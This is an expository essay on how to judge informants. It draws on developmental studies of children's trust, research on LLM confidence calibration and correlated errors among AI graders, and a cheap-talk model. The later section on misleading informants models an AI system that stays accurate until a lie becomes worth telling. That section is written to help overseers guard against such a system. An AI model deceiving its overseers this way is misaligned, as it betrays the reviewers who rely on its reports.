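To use calibration, a judge must treat a confident mistake differently from a mistaken guess. In an experiment by Tenney and colleagues, two witnesses to an accident both got the colour of a ball wrong. One had said she knew it, and the other had said "I think maybe". Once adults learned the true colour, they switched their trust to the witness who had been unsure. Five- and six-year-olds stayed with the one who had been confident throughout, and so did adults given a distracting second task.

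In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues built a Bayesian model of how people judge an informant and compared it with people's choices in five experiments. In the model, an informant may or may not be generally knowledgeable, which affects how likely she is to know any particular fact. If she knows the fact, she almost always reports it correctly, and if she doesn't, she guesses. She also may or may not have *self-knowledge*. An informant with self-knowledge almost always says she is sure when she knows and says she is guessing when she doesn't, while one without it says either at random. The learner sees the claims, the stated confidence and the outcome, then uses Bayes' rule to infer both traits.

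If two informants each give a wrong answer, but one said she was sure and the other said she was guessing, the judge should trust the second much more when she next says she is sure. As a simplified case, suppose that 80% of informants have self-knowledge, meaning that they always say correctly whether they know or are guessing. The rest say they are sure half the time, whether or not they know. Any informant knows the answer half the time. Someone who knows is always right, and someone who guesses is right half the time. An informant who was sure and wrong cannot have self-knowledge, so the next time she says she is sure, she has a 50% chance of knowing and a 75% chance of being right. For an informant who said she was guessing and was wrong, the chance of having self-knowledge rises to 89%. When she next says she is sure, her chance of being right is about 97%.

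In Gelpí's first experiment, 296 adults were shown a machine that played music when certain blocks were on it. An informant said which of two blocks worked better, either claiming to know or saying she was guessing. Participants then saw her block fail all six times and the other work all six times. Next, she recommended one of two new blocks, this time claiming to know whatever she had said before. Participants' odds of following her were about a third as high if she had been confidently wrong as if she had guessed wrong. Other participants saw a less predictable machine, on which her first block worked on two of six tries and the other on two of three. For them, her earlier confidence made no clear difference, perhaps because she could have been right but unlucky.

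The full model fitted these choices far better than versions that left out general knowledge, self-knowledge or both. It also predicted the ratings of 277 other adults without refitting. In a further experiment, 101 adults met two informants who had both been wrong before. The informants now disagreed, and each claimed to be sure. The adults preferred the one who had earlier admitted to guessing.

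Children did not show this pattern. The 118 three-year-olds trusted what they saw the machine do over what the informant had said, choosing her block only 19% of the time after seeing that it did worse. But they followed her on the new blocks about 80% of the time, nearly as often as children who had seen no mistake. Whether she had been sure or guessing made no clear difference. Gelpí and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds track accuracy only a little, and that four-year-olds track accuracy but not calibration.

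The conclusion about four-year-olds is less secure than the one about adults. It comes mainly from refitting models to an earlier experiment by Bridgers and colleagues, whose data favoured the accuracy-only model over the full model by only about 3 to 1. Gelpí and colleagues then tested 145 four-year-olds with two informants. The 49 who saw both informants make a mistake, one confidently and one as a guess, chose about evenly between them afterwards, so they showed no sign of tracking calibration. Their choices also provide little evidence about whether they track accuracy, because both informants had been equally wrong. In the best-fitting model, children tracked neither accuracy nor calibration.

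There is evidence on the other side. In *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020), 84 children aged four to eight watched two women confidently state what was in four boxes, though only one had looked inside. The women then gave different names to some unusual animals. In 58% of cases, children sided with the woman whose earlier confidence had been justified, and 73% called her smarter. Even the four-year-olds favoured her slightly.

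These children might simply have preferred the better-informed woman. If so, they should also have preferred her when both women were hesitant about the boxes. Birch and colleagues ran that version with 76 children aged five to eight and found no preference either way. But a child who cared about both information and calibration would have had a reason to prefer each woman, because one had looked and only the other had good reason to hesitate, and these preferences could have cancelled out. Birch and colleagues take the result to mean that children learn to distrust unjustified confidence several years before they learn to respect justified doubt.

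The experiments also differ in how hard it is to spot bad calibration. The children in Birch's experiment could see immediately, on four occasions, that a woman was claiming to know something she had not seen. The children in the other two experiments heard a single claim, learned later that it was wrong, and then had to recall how sure the speaker had been. Four-year-olds may be able to spot bad calibration only in the easier case. People who question an AI system usually face the harder one, because they find out about its mistakes later, if at all.

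### What language models know and what they convey

A language model's confidence can be judged from its wording and from the probabilities it calculates for possible answers, though readers normally see only the text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each of the letters A to D, and the probability of the letter it chooses tends to be higher when the answer is right.

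*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches the reader. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old. In the first round, 122 people read the models' answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Few of them knew enough about the topics to judge the answers for themselves.

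The researchers then measured the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, and the readers' estimates only 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the set included many questions that the models were unsure of, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only about half of the questions right. The difference in AUC is harder to explain this way. The models' explanations conveyed little of the information in their internal probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

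A second round, with 179 people, used explanations of three lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People gave lower estimates when the wording was less certain, as they should. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase about certainty. Like the children who preferred the puppet with informative claims, they treated detail as evidence of knowledge.

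Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" on its least probable answers and "I am sure" on its most probable ones. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the cases were selected from existing data, they only simulate a model that hedges honestly. People's own final answers did not become more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. A reviewer who can send a doubtful repair to a colleague would gain more from honest hedging.

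Another way to find out how confident a model is is to ask it for a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, all more than a year old, how likely their answers were to be right. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard material such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

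Psychologists have long observed this *hard-easy effect* in people. One explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so as questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence and the informant becomes overconfident.

Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, so that they could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. The models also gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers could check against official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' probabilities averaged 34%, while the true figure was under 10%.

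The models' calibration differed a good deal. On the lifespan questions, the five models sold as reasoning models gave probabilities that were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 15 points for the six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3's stated probabilities averaged 80%, but it was right 53% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 53%, and it was right 54% of the time. A judge therefore has to measure each system's calibration separately, and again when the system changes.

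### Asking for probabilities and scoring them

The software reviewer can ask the AI system for the probability that each repair is correct and compare its answers with what he later finds out. The Brier score, where lower is better, suits this because an informant gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. If the system thinks a repair is 60% likely to work and says 60%, its expected score is 0.24. If it says 90% or 30%, its expected score is 0.33. Training on this score would therefore reward honest probabilities.

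The reviewer can benefit even from badly calibrated numbers. If repairs rated 95% fail less often than repairs rated 85%, he can check the lowest-rated ones first without believing either figure. To decide which repairs to accept without checking, he needs either accurate figures or a record of how often repairs at each rating have failed. He can also record how often the system has been right when it wrote "certainly" or "probably".

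Such a record takes many answers to build, because each level of confidence needs its own. If the system's "90%" repairs worked only 80% of the time, it would still have about a 12% chance of getting at least 27 out of 30 right, which would match or exceed its stated confidence. And if the reviewer learns from easy repairs that "90%" means 95%, the hard-easy effect suggests he will trust the system too much on difficult ones.

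The judge should also allow the system to say that it does not know. Imagine two systems that each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, so that a test counting only correct answers would rate them the same. On the other 40 questions, the first system gives 30 wrong answers and declines 10 times, while the second gives 4 wrong answers and declines 36 times. When they do answer, the first is right 67% of the time and the second 94%.

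Such a test also encourages guessing, since a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. Subtracting points for wrong answers discourages this. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the system is more than 75% likely to be right. The reviewer can set the penalty according to how much damage a bad repair would do compared with the benefit of a good one.

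## Counting agreement between informants

A judge who is unsure about one informant can ask another. If the second gives the same answer, the judge usually becomes more confident. How much more confident it should be depends on whether the two informants could have made mistakes independently.

Suppose three informants each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one informant's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

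0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three informants are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two of them only repeat what the third tells them, the majority is right whenever the third is, which is 70% of the time.

When an independent informant who is right 70% of the time asserts a claim, Bayes' rule multiplies the claim's odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If the claim starts at 50%, three such informants who agree raise its probability to about 93%. If two assert it and one denies it, the probability is 70%, because the denial cancels one of the assertions. If all three rely on one source, their agreement raises the probability only to 70%.

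Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. When two of these independent informants agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 84% of the time. If each question has ten possible answers and mistakes are spread evenly across the nine wrong ones, they are right 98% of the time when they agree. For example, two strangers who both call a squeegee a "toma" have probably both learned the word. The advantage shrinks if one wrong answer is especially tempting, because informants can then make the same mistake independently.

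### Children and majorities

In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) showed 32 three- and four-year-olds films of four women with three unfamiliar objects. When a voice asked for the "modi", three women pointed to one object and the fourth to another. Three-year-olds chose the majority's object 67% of the time and four-year-olds 70%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Three pointing hands might have attracted more attention than one, so in a second experiment two women pointed with one hand each and the dissenter pointed with both. Children still preferred the majority's object.

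Then everyone left except the dissenter and one woman from the majority, who gave conflicting names for new objects. In the first experiment, the children accepted the majority woman's names about 60% of the time. They trusted the dissenter somewhat less because she had disagreed with the others, even though nobody had shown that she was wrong.

Children can reject a majority's answer when they know the dissenter is better informed. Einav (2014), in *Does the Majority Always Know Best?*, had 103 children aged four to six guess what was in hidden drawings, such as a ball or an orange. Four puppets looked at each drawing, and three disagreed with the fourth. Some children were told that the dissenting puppet had drawn the picture himself, and the others that an absent person had drawn it. Six-year-olds sided with the majority on an average of 3.47 of four drawings when the artist was absent,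 but on only 0.56 when the dissenter was the artist. For five-year-olds, the averages were 3.15 and 1.30.

Four-year-olds also favoured the artist, but when the artist was absent they showed no clear preference for the majority (2.31 out of four). This result may differ from the earlier study's because the subject was different. An object's name depends largely on what most people call it, so a majority is especially good evidence about words.

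Young children find it harder to disregard a majority that has been wrong before. In *Four- to Six-Year-Old Children's Sensitivity to Reliability Versus Consensus* (Bernard, Proust and Clément, 2015), some children saw three women misname four familiar objects, such as by calling a cup a sponge, while a fourth woman named them correctly. For other children, the majority was right and the dissenter was wrong. The four women then pointed out unfamiliar objects, again disagreeing three to one. The table shows how often the 132 children chose the majority's object. Choosing at random would give 33%.

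| Age | Majority had been accurate | Majority had been inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 60% | 58% |
| Five | 78% | 52% |
| Six | 88% | 31% |

The majority's record made almost no difference to the four-year-olds. But four-year-olds clearly preferred the accurate informant when Pasquini and colleagues gave them only two to choose from. Bernard and colleagues suggest that the younger children followed the group because they wanted to belong to it.

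The six-year-olds' good sense depended on the order in which they got the evidence. In another experiment, children first saw the majority and the dissenter disagree about unfamiliar objects, and afterwards learned that the majority misnamed familiar ones. Six-year-olds still followed the majority about 72% of the time. They may have concluded from the first round that the majority was reliable and been slow to revise that opinion.

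Expertise can also outweigh a majority. Einav (2017), in *Thinking for themselves?*, notes that findings differ on the age at which children recognise that they should not follow a majority, with some studies finding it at four and others at five or six.

### Agreeing in public

Children sometimes repeat a majority's answer without believing it. Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, tested four-year-olds in groups of four. Each child sat in a booth with a picture book and said whether an animal was the daddy, mommy or baby size. Three of the books were identical. The fourth sometimes showed a different size, and the child who had it always answered last. In the first experiment, with 24 groups, these children gave their peers' answer on 37.5% of the pages that differed, but were right 97% of the time when the books matched.

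In the second experiment, with 18 groups, a lamp signalled whether the child should answer aloud or point silently. When the child pointed, only the experimenter knew the answer. Children went along with their peers on 31.5% of the differing pages when they spoke and 9.3% when they pointed, so most of the conformity affected only what they said in public. Bernard and colleagues describe a similar result from Corriveau and Harris. Children who had deferred to a majority about which strip was longest went back to trusting their eyes when they needed a strip long enough to cross a river.

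These children could see the right answer for themselves. A child who hears an unfamiliar word can't check it by looking, so the experiments do not show that she is merely being polite when she accepts the majority's name for a modi. But they illustrate why a judge should question informants separately, because the four children in a group often agreed aloud even though one of them was looking at a different picture.

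### Several informants with one source

Einav's 2017 study tested whether children see this problem. The 92 children had to complete a book about an invented country, Markovia, with help from two groups of three young women who had taken a lesson about it. Barriers kept the women in one group from seeing each other's answers, while those in the other group leaned over and looked before answering. The women within each group always agreed, but the two groups gave different answers.

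Children aged eight and nine chose the independent group's answer on an average of 2.44 of four questions and the other group's on 1.16. Five-year-olds favored the other group, choosing its answer on 2.04 questions and the independent group's on 1.50. Six-year-olds were divided, and one defended the women who had looked by saying that "if they're copying, it might be the right thing." Of 20 adults, 17 chose the independent group's answer every time.

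Philosophers disagree about whether agreement from people who repeat a claim is evidence for it. Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that people who repeat an expert indiscriminately add no evidence, however many there are. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who repeat a claim can judge whether its source is credible, so their agreement is some evidence. Both views are consistent with the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that an informant makes a claim if it is true, divided by the chance if it is false. A copier who would repeat the claim whether or not it was true has a ratio of 1. One who repeats every true claim but rejects one false claim in five has a ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25. An independent informant who is right 70% of the time has a much higher ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33.

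Younger children notice when a consensus has no evidence behind it. Kim and Spelke (2020), in *Learning from multiple informants*, showed four-year-olds cartoon characters who disagreed about what was in a box. In one version, a character looked inside and whispered to two friends, and all three then named the same object. A character without friends also looked, and named a different object. Children tended to believe the three, though only one of them had looked. In another version, the character with friends announced that she would only pretend to know, and children sided with the character without friends, who had looked. With 16 children in each version, the study was too small to measure precisely how strong these preferences are.

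Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, tested more directly whether children discount shared evidence. In the first of three experiments, 108 four- and five-year-olds saw two jars, one with five red balls for every yellow one and the other with the reverse. An experimenter secretly filled a bag from one jar. Her friends looked at balls from the bag and said which jar they thought the balls came from. The friends either each saw a different ball or passed around the same one. Some children then heard another friend disagree, while others drew a ball themselves, in the color more common in the other jar.

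Each red ball multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red jar by five, and a yellow ball divides them by five. If three friends saw separate red balls and the child drew a yellow one, the odds are 5³/5, or 25 to 1, in favour of that jar. If the friends shared one red ball, the odds are even. A model of how people should reason, which allowed for friends who did not always name the more likely jar, predicted that children would side with the majority 26 percentage points more often when the friends had seen separate balls than when they had shared one. The children actually did so 1.4 points less often. Children who drew their own ball sided with the majority only about a quarter of the time, however many balls the friends had seen.

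When Gelpí and colleagues showed children the evidence directly, without any testimony, the children's choices fitted the model, so the statistics were not the obstacle. The hard part seems to be working out from what informants say which evidence they saw, and whether they saw the same evidence.

The age at which children discount reports that share a source depends on how clearly the task shows that the source is shared. Gelpí and colleagues describe an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which three- to five-year-olds preferred a group whose members had all looked at the options to one where a single member had looked and the rest copied. In another, by Aboody and colleagues, informants said which way a hamster had run. Six-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, had more confidence in a group that relied on three original witnesses than in one that relied on a single witness. Adults discount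 shared evidence when it is clear who saw what, but in other experiments they trusted several reports from one source as much as reports from several sources.

### Asking several AI systems

It is usually much harder to tell whether AI systems share a source. The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model again, which helps if its errors are random slips. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each question right on each attempt, taking the majority answer from three attempts raises its accuracy to 78.4%. Accuracy stays at 70% if the model is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Repetition can even make a wrong answer more likely. On a question that the model gets right in 40% of attempts, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

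A model often gives the same answer when asked again. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied AI systems that grade work against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items. Another grader, Perplexity's Decider, gave identical verdicts on every item it graded twice, but this consistency was no evidence that the verdicts were right. The four-year-olds in Kim and Spelke's study were rightly no more persuaded by a character who repeated her report three times than by one who gave it once.

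Two studies from 2025 that Rao and Callison-Burch cite suggest that using models from different developers does not make their errors independent. One compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. The other found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, agreement between the best systems will be weaker evidence than their individual accuracy suggests.

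Rao and Callison-Burch's own experiment compared graders of different designs. The Decider and a similar system called Jev return a probability for each permitted grade and write no text. The other graders were language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before they answer. All the graders were given the same essays, chatbot replies, chemistry answers and other material that humans had already graded.

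The researchers compared Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with several ordered grades with the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong grade. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have matched. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% matched, compared with 47.9% expected from independent errors. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

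These were the errors where repetition was most likely. Across all of Jev's errors on these criteria, the language models repeated its wrong grade 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six of the seven sets of material, and 9 points more often on the seventh. Some of the "errors" may also have been reasonable grades, because where several people had graded the same item, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors.

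Shared instructions could explain part of the pattern. Every grader read the same criteria, which may have left out conventions that the human graders knew. Shared training could also have contributed, because an OpenAI model closely related to Luna labeled some of the Decider's training data. The two graders are therefore not fully independent, even though they come from different companies. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell how much each cause contributed.

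Whatever the cause, no jury of graders had a typical result clearly better than that of the most accurate single grader. A panel of AI judges that votes on a debate could have the same weakness.

### Measuring dependence

A judge can estimate how far two informants share errors by testing both on questions with known answers. Rao and Callison-Burch take the questions that one informant got wrong and count how often the second gave the same wrong answer. They compare this with how often the second informant gives that wrong answer to other questions of the same kind with the same correct answer. The comparison matters because two strict graders will often agree on a low grade without sharing any more specific mistake.

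Suppose the software reviewer has two AI systems assess 200 old repairs that he now knows to be sound or faulty, and each system gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, he would expect both to be wrong on about 2 repairs, and when they agreed, they would be right 98.8% of the time. Suppose they are in fact both wrong on 12. They then agree on 184 repairs and are right on 172 of them, or 93.5%. The second system's agreement still raises accuracy above the first system's 90%, but by far less than the reviewer would have expected had he assumed independent errors.

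The estimate depends on the number of errors as well as the number of questions. If each system erred on only 1% of repairs, the reviewer would need about 2,000 old repairs to see 20 errors from each. The systems' errors may also be more strongly correlated on difficult repairs than on the ones he can check. When both systems give the same "wrong" answer, the mistake may be in his answer key.

### What a lone dissent is worth

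A judge who only counts votes will miss the difference between independent informants and informants who share a source. If three independent informants are each right 70% of the time, a dissenter must be right about 93% of the time to outweigh them. If the three share one source, the dissenter only has to be more reliable than that source.

On essays by English learners, the Decider gave the same score as the human raters 47% of the time, while Google's Gemini did so 30% of the time and Jev, Luna and the DeepSeek model 13% to 15%. A vote among the five graders could easily have overruled the one that was most often right. Nearly half of the human scores depended on how the researchers rounded the raters' average, so the size of the Decider's lead is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain the lead.

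A judge can also use disagreements to decide what to check. In the reviewer's test, the two systems disagree on 16 of the 200 repairs, and each is wrong on 8 of those. By checking these 16, he would catch 8 of the first system's 20 errors. The other 12 are among the repairs on which both systems agree, so he has to check some of those as well.

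## Allowing for an informant who may want to mislead

The methods described so far work best when an informant's errors are accidental. An informant who means to mislead can choose where to err, answering every test question correctly, sounding certain of a lie, and agreeing with other sources on everything except the one claim the judge is meant to believe. According to Sperber and colleagues, the major problem with believing what others say is their interests and honesty, more than their competence.

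Watching an informant for signs of lying doesn't help a judge much. Mascaro and Morin report that no simple behaviour, such as blushing or shifting eyes, reliably reveals a lie. Laypeople and experts are both poor at detecting lies from behaviour alone, even in people they know well. The judge therefore has to think about what the informant wants.

### Adults who mislead children

In Couillard and Woodward's 1999 bowl game, three-year-olds kept following a woman's misleading pointing. Vikram Jaswal and his students found similar trust in misleading speech in 2010. The Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told* describes how an adult hid a sticker under one of two cups, then told a three-year-old it was under the other. She repeated this for eight rounds, with a new pair of cups each time. Nine of the 16 children who heard her never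 found a sticker, though a child choosing at random would have only a 1 in 256 chance of missing all eight. For other children, the adult silently put an arrow on the wrong cup, and these children quickly learned to look under the other one.

Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011) tested whether 90 children aged three to five could learn from seeing someone else deceived. The children watched videos in which a "helper" showed other adults which box held stickers, or a "tricker" sent them to the wrong one. The helper or tricker then advised the child. According to New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* (2011), three-year-olds followed the advice of 94% of the helpers and 91% of the trickers. Four-year-olds could tell who was lying but often took the liar's advice anyway. Only the five-year-olds used what they had seen to decide whether to follow the advice they were given.

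The five-year-olds also followed helpers only 60% of the time, and the four-year-olds 68%. A child who relied on the videos should have followed the helpers every time. Some of the older children's distrust was therefore general suspicion, which leads a judge to reject good advice as well as bad.

*The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) divides the problem into three parts. When a kind and a mean informant disagreed, children as young as three preferred the kind one's claim. When the experimenter described a lone informant as a liar, three-year-olds still believed him, while four-year-olds understood that his claim was false. In the last study, the experimenter said only that the informant meant to deceive, so the children had to work out that he would probably lie. This ability appeared at about four and improved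 over the next two years.

Mascaro and Sperber conclude that preferring kind people, understanding that a lie is false and recognising an intention to deceive are separate abilities. The ages at which children succeed don't prove this on their own, because each study also required more reasoning than the one before. But the separation would explain why three-year-olds do better with two informants than with a single misleading one.

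### Why speech is hard to distrust

Weak self-control does not seem to be the main reason that three-year-olds trust a misleading adult. Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt (2013), in *Young children's trust in overtly misleading advice*, tested this in five studies with 212 three- and four-year-olds. A puppet called the Big Bad Wolf advised children on which of two boxes held a sticker. Three-year-olds did not consistently reject his advice, whatever form it took. They did better when they believed the misleading cue came from a mechanical device, even though they still had to choose the opposite of what it indicated, so self-control does not explain why the Wolf was harder to resist. Self-control still played a part, since children with more of it did better with the device.

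Attempts to communicate seem to have a special effect on young children. In an experiment that Mascaro and Morin describe, three-year-olds watched one person hide a ball under a cup while another looked away. The children could tell which person was better informed when each then grasped a different cup, but not when each pointed to a different cup, although they remembered who had hidden the ball.

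Jaswal's three-year-olds learned to avoid an arrow, which is also a way of communicating. In *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, Mascaro and Sperber (2019) asked whether avoiding such a signal shows distrust. In their first experiment, a mean puppet who did not want the child to find a pompom always put a square of paper on the empty box. The 25 three- and four-year-olds chose the marked box 62% of the time at first, and 16% of the time in the last two of ten rounds. Then a nice puppet, who wanted the child to succeed, placed the paper instead. If the children had been avoiding the marked box because they distrusted the mean puppet, they should now have chosen it, but they did so only 20% of the time. Another 12 children, who met only the nice puppet, chose it 62.5% of the time.

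Mascaro and Sperber suggest that the children had never stopped trusting the mean puppet, but had decided that the paper meant "empty". Speech is harder to reinterpret in this way, because a child already knows what "it's under the yellow cup" means.

A second experiment, which used an arrow with 28 children, gave less clear results. After feedback, children chose the indicated box 50% of the time with the mean puppet and 66% with the nice one, a difference that could be due to chance. The 11 children who had learned to avoid the arrow kept avoiding it, choosing its box only 18% of the time. Mascaro and Sperber acknowledge that these children may have been acting out of habit. Either way, a child who avoids a misleading arrow may not have become suspicious of the person using it.

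*Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties* (Mascaro, Morin and Sperber, 2016) reports three studies with 125 children that tested whether young children expect communication to be helpful. Three-year-olds could hide information and tell lies in simple settings, but tended to be honest when the same settings gave them a chance to inform someone. Four-year-olds could treat a statement as false but still trusted deceptive informants.

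Young children's memory errors fit this account. Mascaro and Morin report that three-year-olds could work out where a hidden object was when an experimenter told them that a puppet's hint was "not true". But many then recalled that the puppet had indicated the right box, even though they correctly remembered which box it had touched. They had misremembered only what the puppet communicated.

Practice at deceiving others can make young children harder to deceive. In *Training young children in strategic deception promotes epistemic vigilance* (2022), researchers taught some of eighty Singaporean three-year-olds to deceive and taught the others about conservation, for example that pouring water into a taller glass does not change the amount. The children taught to deceive became better at resisting an informant who gave objects misleading names, but not at resisting one who pointed to the wrong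 location. They seem not to have learned the general lesson that people with a motive to mislead may do so in any form.

A child also doesn't have to be a practised liar to become suspicious. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* is a study of children from a Namibian San community, and its title states the main result.

### Judging motives

An informant's manner is an easy cue to motive, but not a very good one. In *When do children trust the expert?*, Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013) introduced preschoolers to twin brothers, one an expert on eagles and the other on bicycles, who gave different names for obscure objects. Four- and five-year-olds modestly preferred the brother whose expertise was relevant. In the next experiment, one brother was nice and the other nasty in expression, posture and tone of voice. Jarrett (2013) reports in *Young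 children trust kindness over expertise* that children sided with the nice brother 70% of the time, and that expertise helped a brother only if he was also nice. When one brother had no relevant expertise, children sided with the nice one 62% of the time, and 65% if he was also the expert.

This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis by Tong and colleagues, in which four- to six-year-olds sided with the more knowledgeable informant even when her social characteristics were less appealing. One possible explanation is that a foreign accent, for example, gives a child no reason to expect lies, whereas nastiness does. A child who thinks a nasty expert may mislead her has reason to ignore his expertise. But most deceivers don't find it hard to be pleasant, so she can learn little about his intentions from his manner.

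An informant's incentives are harder to fake. In *Why should I trust you?*, Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2018) had 95 children look for a ball in one of two boxes. A puppet saw where the experimenter hid it. In a cooperative version, the child and the puppet each won a sticker if the child found the ball. In a competitive version, the puppet won only if the child failed. When the experimenter left the room, the puppet whispered that the ball was in the box that was actually empty. Nobody had warned the children that the puppet might lie. The table shows how many children chose the box the puppet hadn't named.

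| | Cooperative | Competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds, first hint | 0 of 24 | 6 of 23 |
| Seven-year-olds, first hint | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Five-year-olds, after one false hint | 13 of 24 | 20 of 23 |
| Seven-year-olds, after one false hint | 21 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Even at seven, more than half of the children believed a competitor's first hint. Yet when asked afterwards, 21 of the 22 seven-year-olds in the competitive version who answered said that the puppet had meant to trick them. Most could recognise the motive once they had lost a sticker because of the lie, but had not considered it before believing the hint.

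A judge may be harder to mislead if warned first. Stengelin and colleagues describe an earlier game by Sher, Koenig and Rustichini in which the rules had an adult give the child hints and win if the child chose wrongly. About half of the five-year-olds and almost all of the seven-year-olds mistrusted the first hint. Stengelin and colleagues suggest that the rules alerted these children that the adult might lie. *Learning Who Knows What* cites other work in which preschoolers rejected deceptive claims much more often after an explicit warning about the speaker's intentions.

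After one false hint, most children mistrusted the puppet even when it had nothing to gain by misleading them. The exception was the five-year-olds in the cooperative version, who split about evenly and may have been guessing. One seven-year-old girl followed the competitor's second hint because she thought the puppet would expect her to mistrust it and would therefore tell the truth. Her reasoning shows why doing the opposite of what a liar says works only while the liar doesn't expect it.

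### A good record can be spent

Children in these experiments mostly become suspicious after catching an informant in a lie. Stengelin and colleagues cite a study in which five- and six-year-olds gave more weight to an informant's past accuracy than to whether the informant had meant to mislead. So an informant who only needs to deceive them once can easily do so after telling the truth for a while.

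A long run of correct answers is evidence that an informant knows the subject, but may not be evidence of good intentions. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that an informant is a deceiver who answers as accurately as it can until a lie is worth telling, and a 90% chance that it is honest and errs on 2% of questions. The honest informant has about a 55% chance of a perfect score on 30 test questions. A deceiver who knows all the answers has a 100% chance. By Bayes' rule, a perfect score raises the probability of a deceiver from 10% to about 17%. If the two kinds of informant are equally knowledgeable, the probability stays at 10%, however many test questions the judge asks.

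Whether a lie is worth telling depends on what the informant stands to lose. Suppose an informant earns one unit for each honest answer, and after each answer there is a 95% chance that the judge will come back. An informant who stays honest can expect to earn 20 units in total, including the current one. If the judge would discover a lie and end the relationship, lying is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 20 units. The informant will therefore tell the truth about small matters but may lie about a large one. If the judge would never find out, even a small gain makes lying worthwhile.

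A judge can make lying less attractive by keeping the stakes of each decision small compared with what the informant stands to gain from future dealings, and by finding out afterwards which claims were true. For example, the software reviewer could let an AI system change one minor component at a time instead of handing over the whole program after a month of good repairs. This works only if the system has something to lose and expects to lose it if a lie is discovered.

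A judge can also rely on someone else's vigilance. Comparative Minds Research Group's *Trusting the vigilant* describes research by Mazzarella, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in which children tended to prefer informants who had been vigilant towards deception. In related work on inaccurate claims, children began to prefer vigilant informants over gullible ones at around age six.

The preference makes sense because people pass on much of what they hear. As with copied answers, a repeated claim is extra evidence only if the person repeating it would have rejected some false claims.

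### Cheap talk and disclosure

Economists have studied how much a judge can learn from an informant whose interests are known. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed *cheap talk*, which means statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and that the listener cannot check.

Suppose a car needs repairs worth anything from £0 to £1,000, with all amounts equally likely. The owner wants to pay for exactly the work the car needs, but the mechanic wants him to pay for £100 more. The mechanic can't credibly give an exact figure, because if the owner believed it, the mechanic would add £100, and if the owner always subtracted £100, the mechanic would add £200.

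But the mechanic can credibly be vague. Suppose he calls anything under £300 a small job and anything above it a big one. The owner then approves the average for that category, £150 or £650. A mechanic who finds exactly £300 of damage would like the owner to approve £400, which is £250 away from either amount, so either description suits him equally. If he finds less damage, he does better by calling the job small, and if he finds more, by calling it big, so he gains nothing by lying.

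In this model, both sides want to minimise the squared difference between the amount approved and the amount they prefer. If *b* is the gap between their preferred amounts as a fraction of the whole range, the mechanic can credibly use *N* categories only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a gap of £100, *b* is 0.1 and the limit is two categories. A gap below about £83 allows three. At £250 or more, the owner can't rely on the mechanic even to distinguish small jobs from big ones, and so learns nothing from what the mechanic says.

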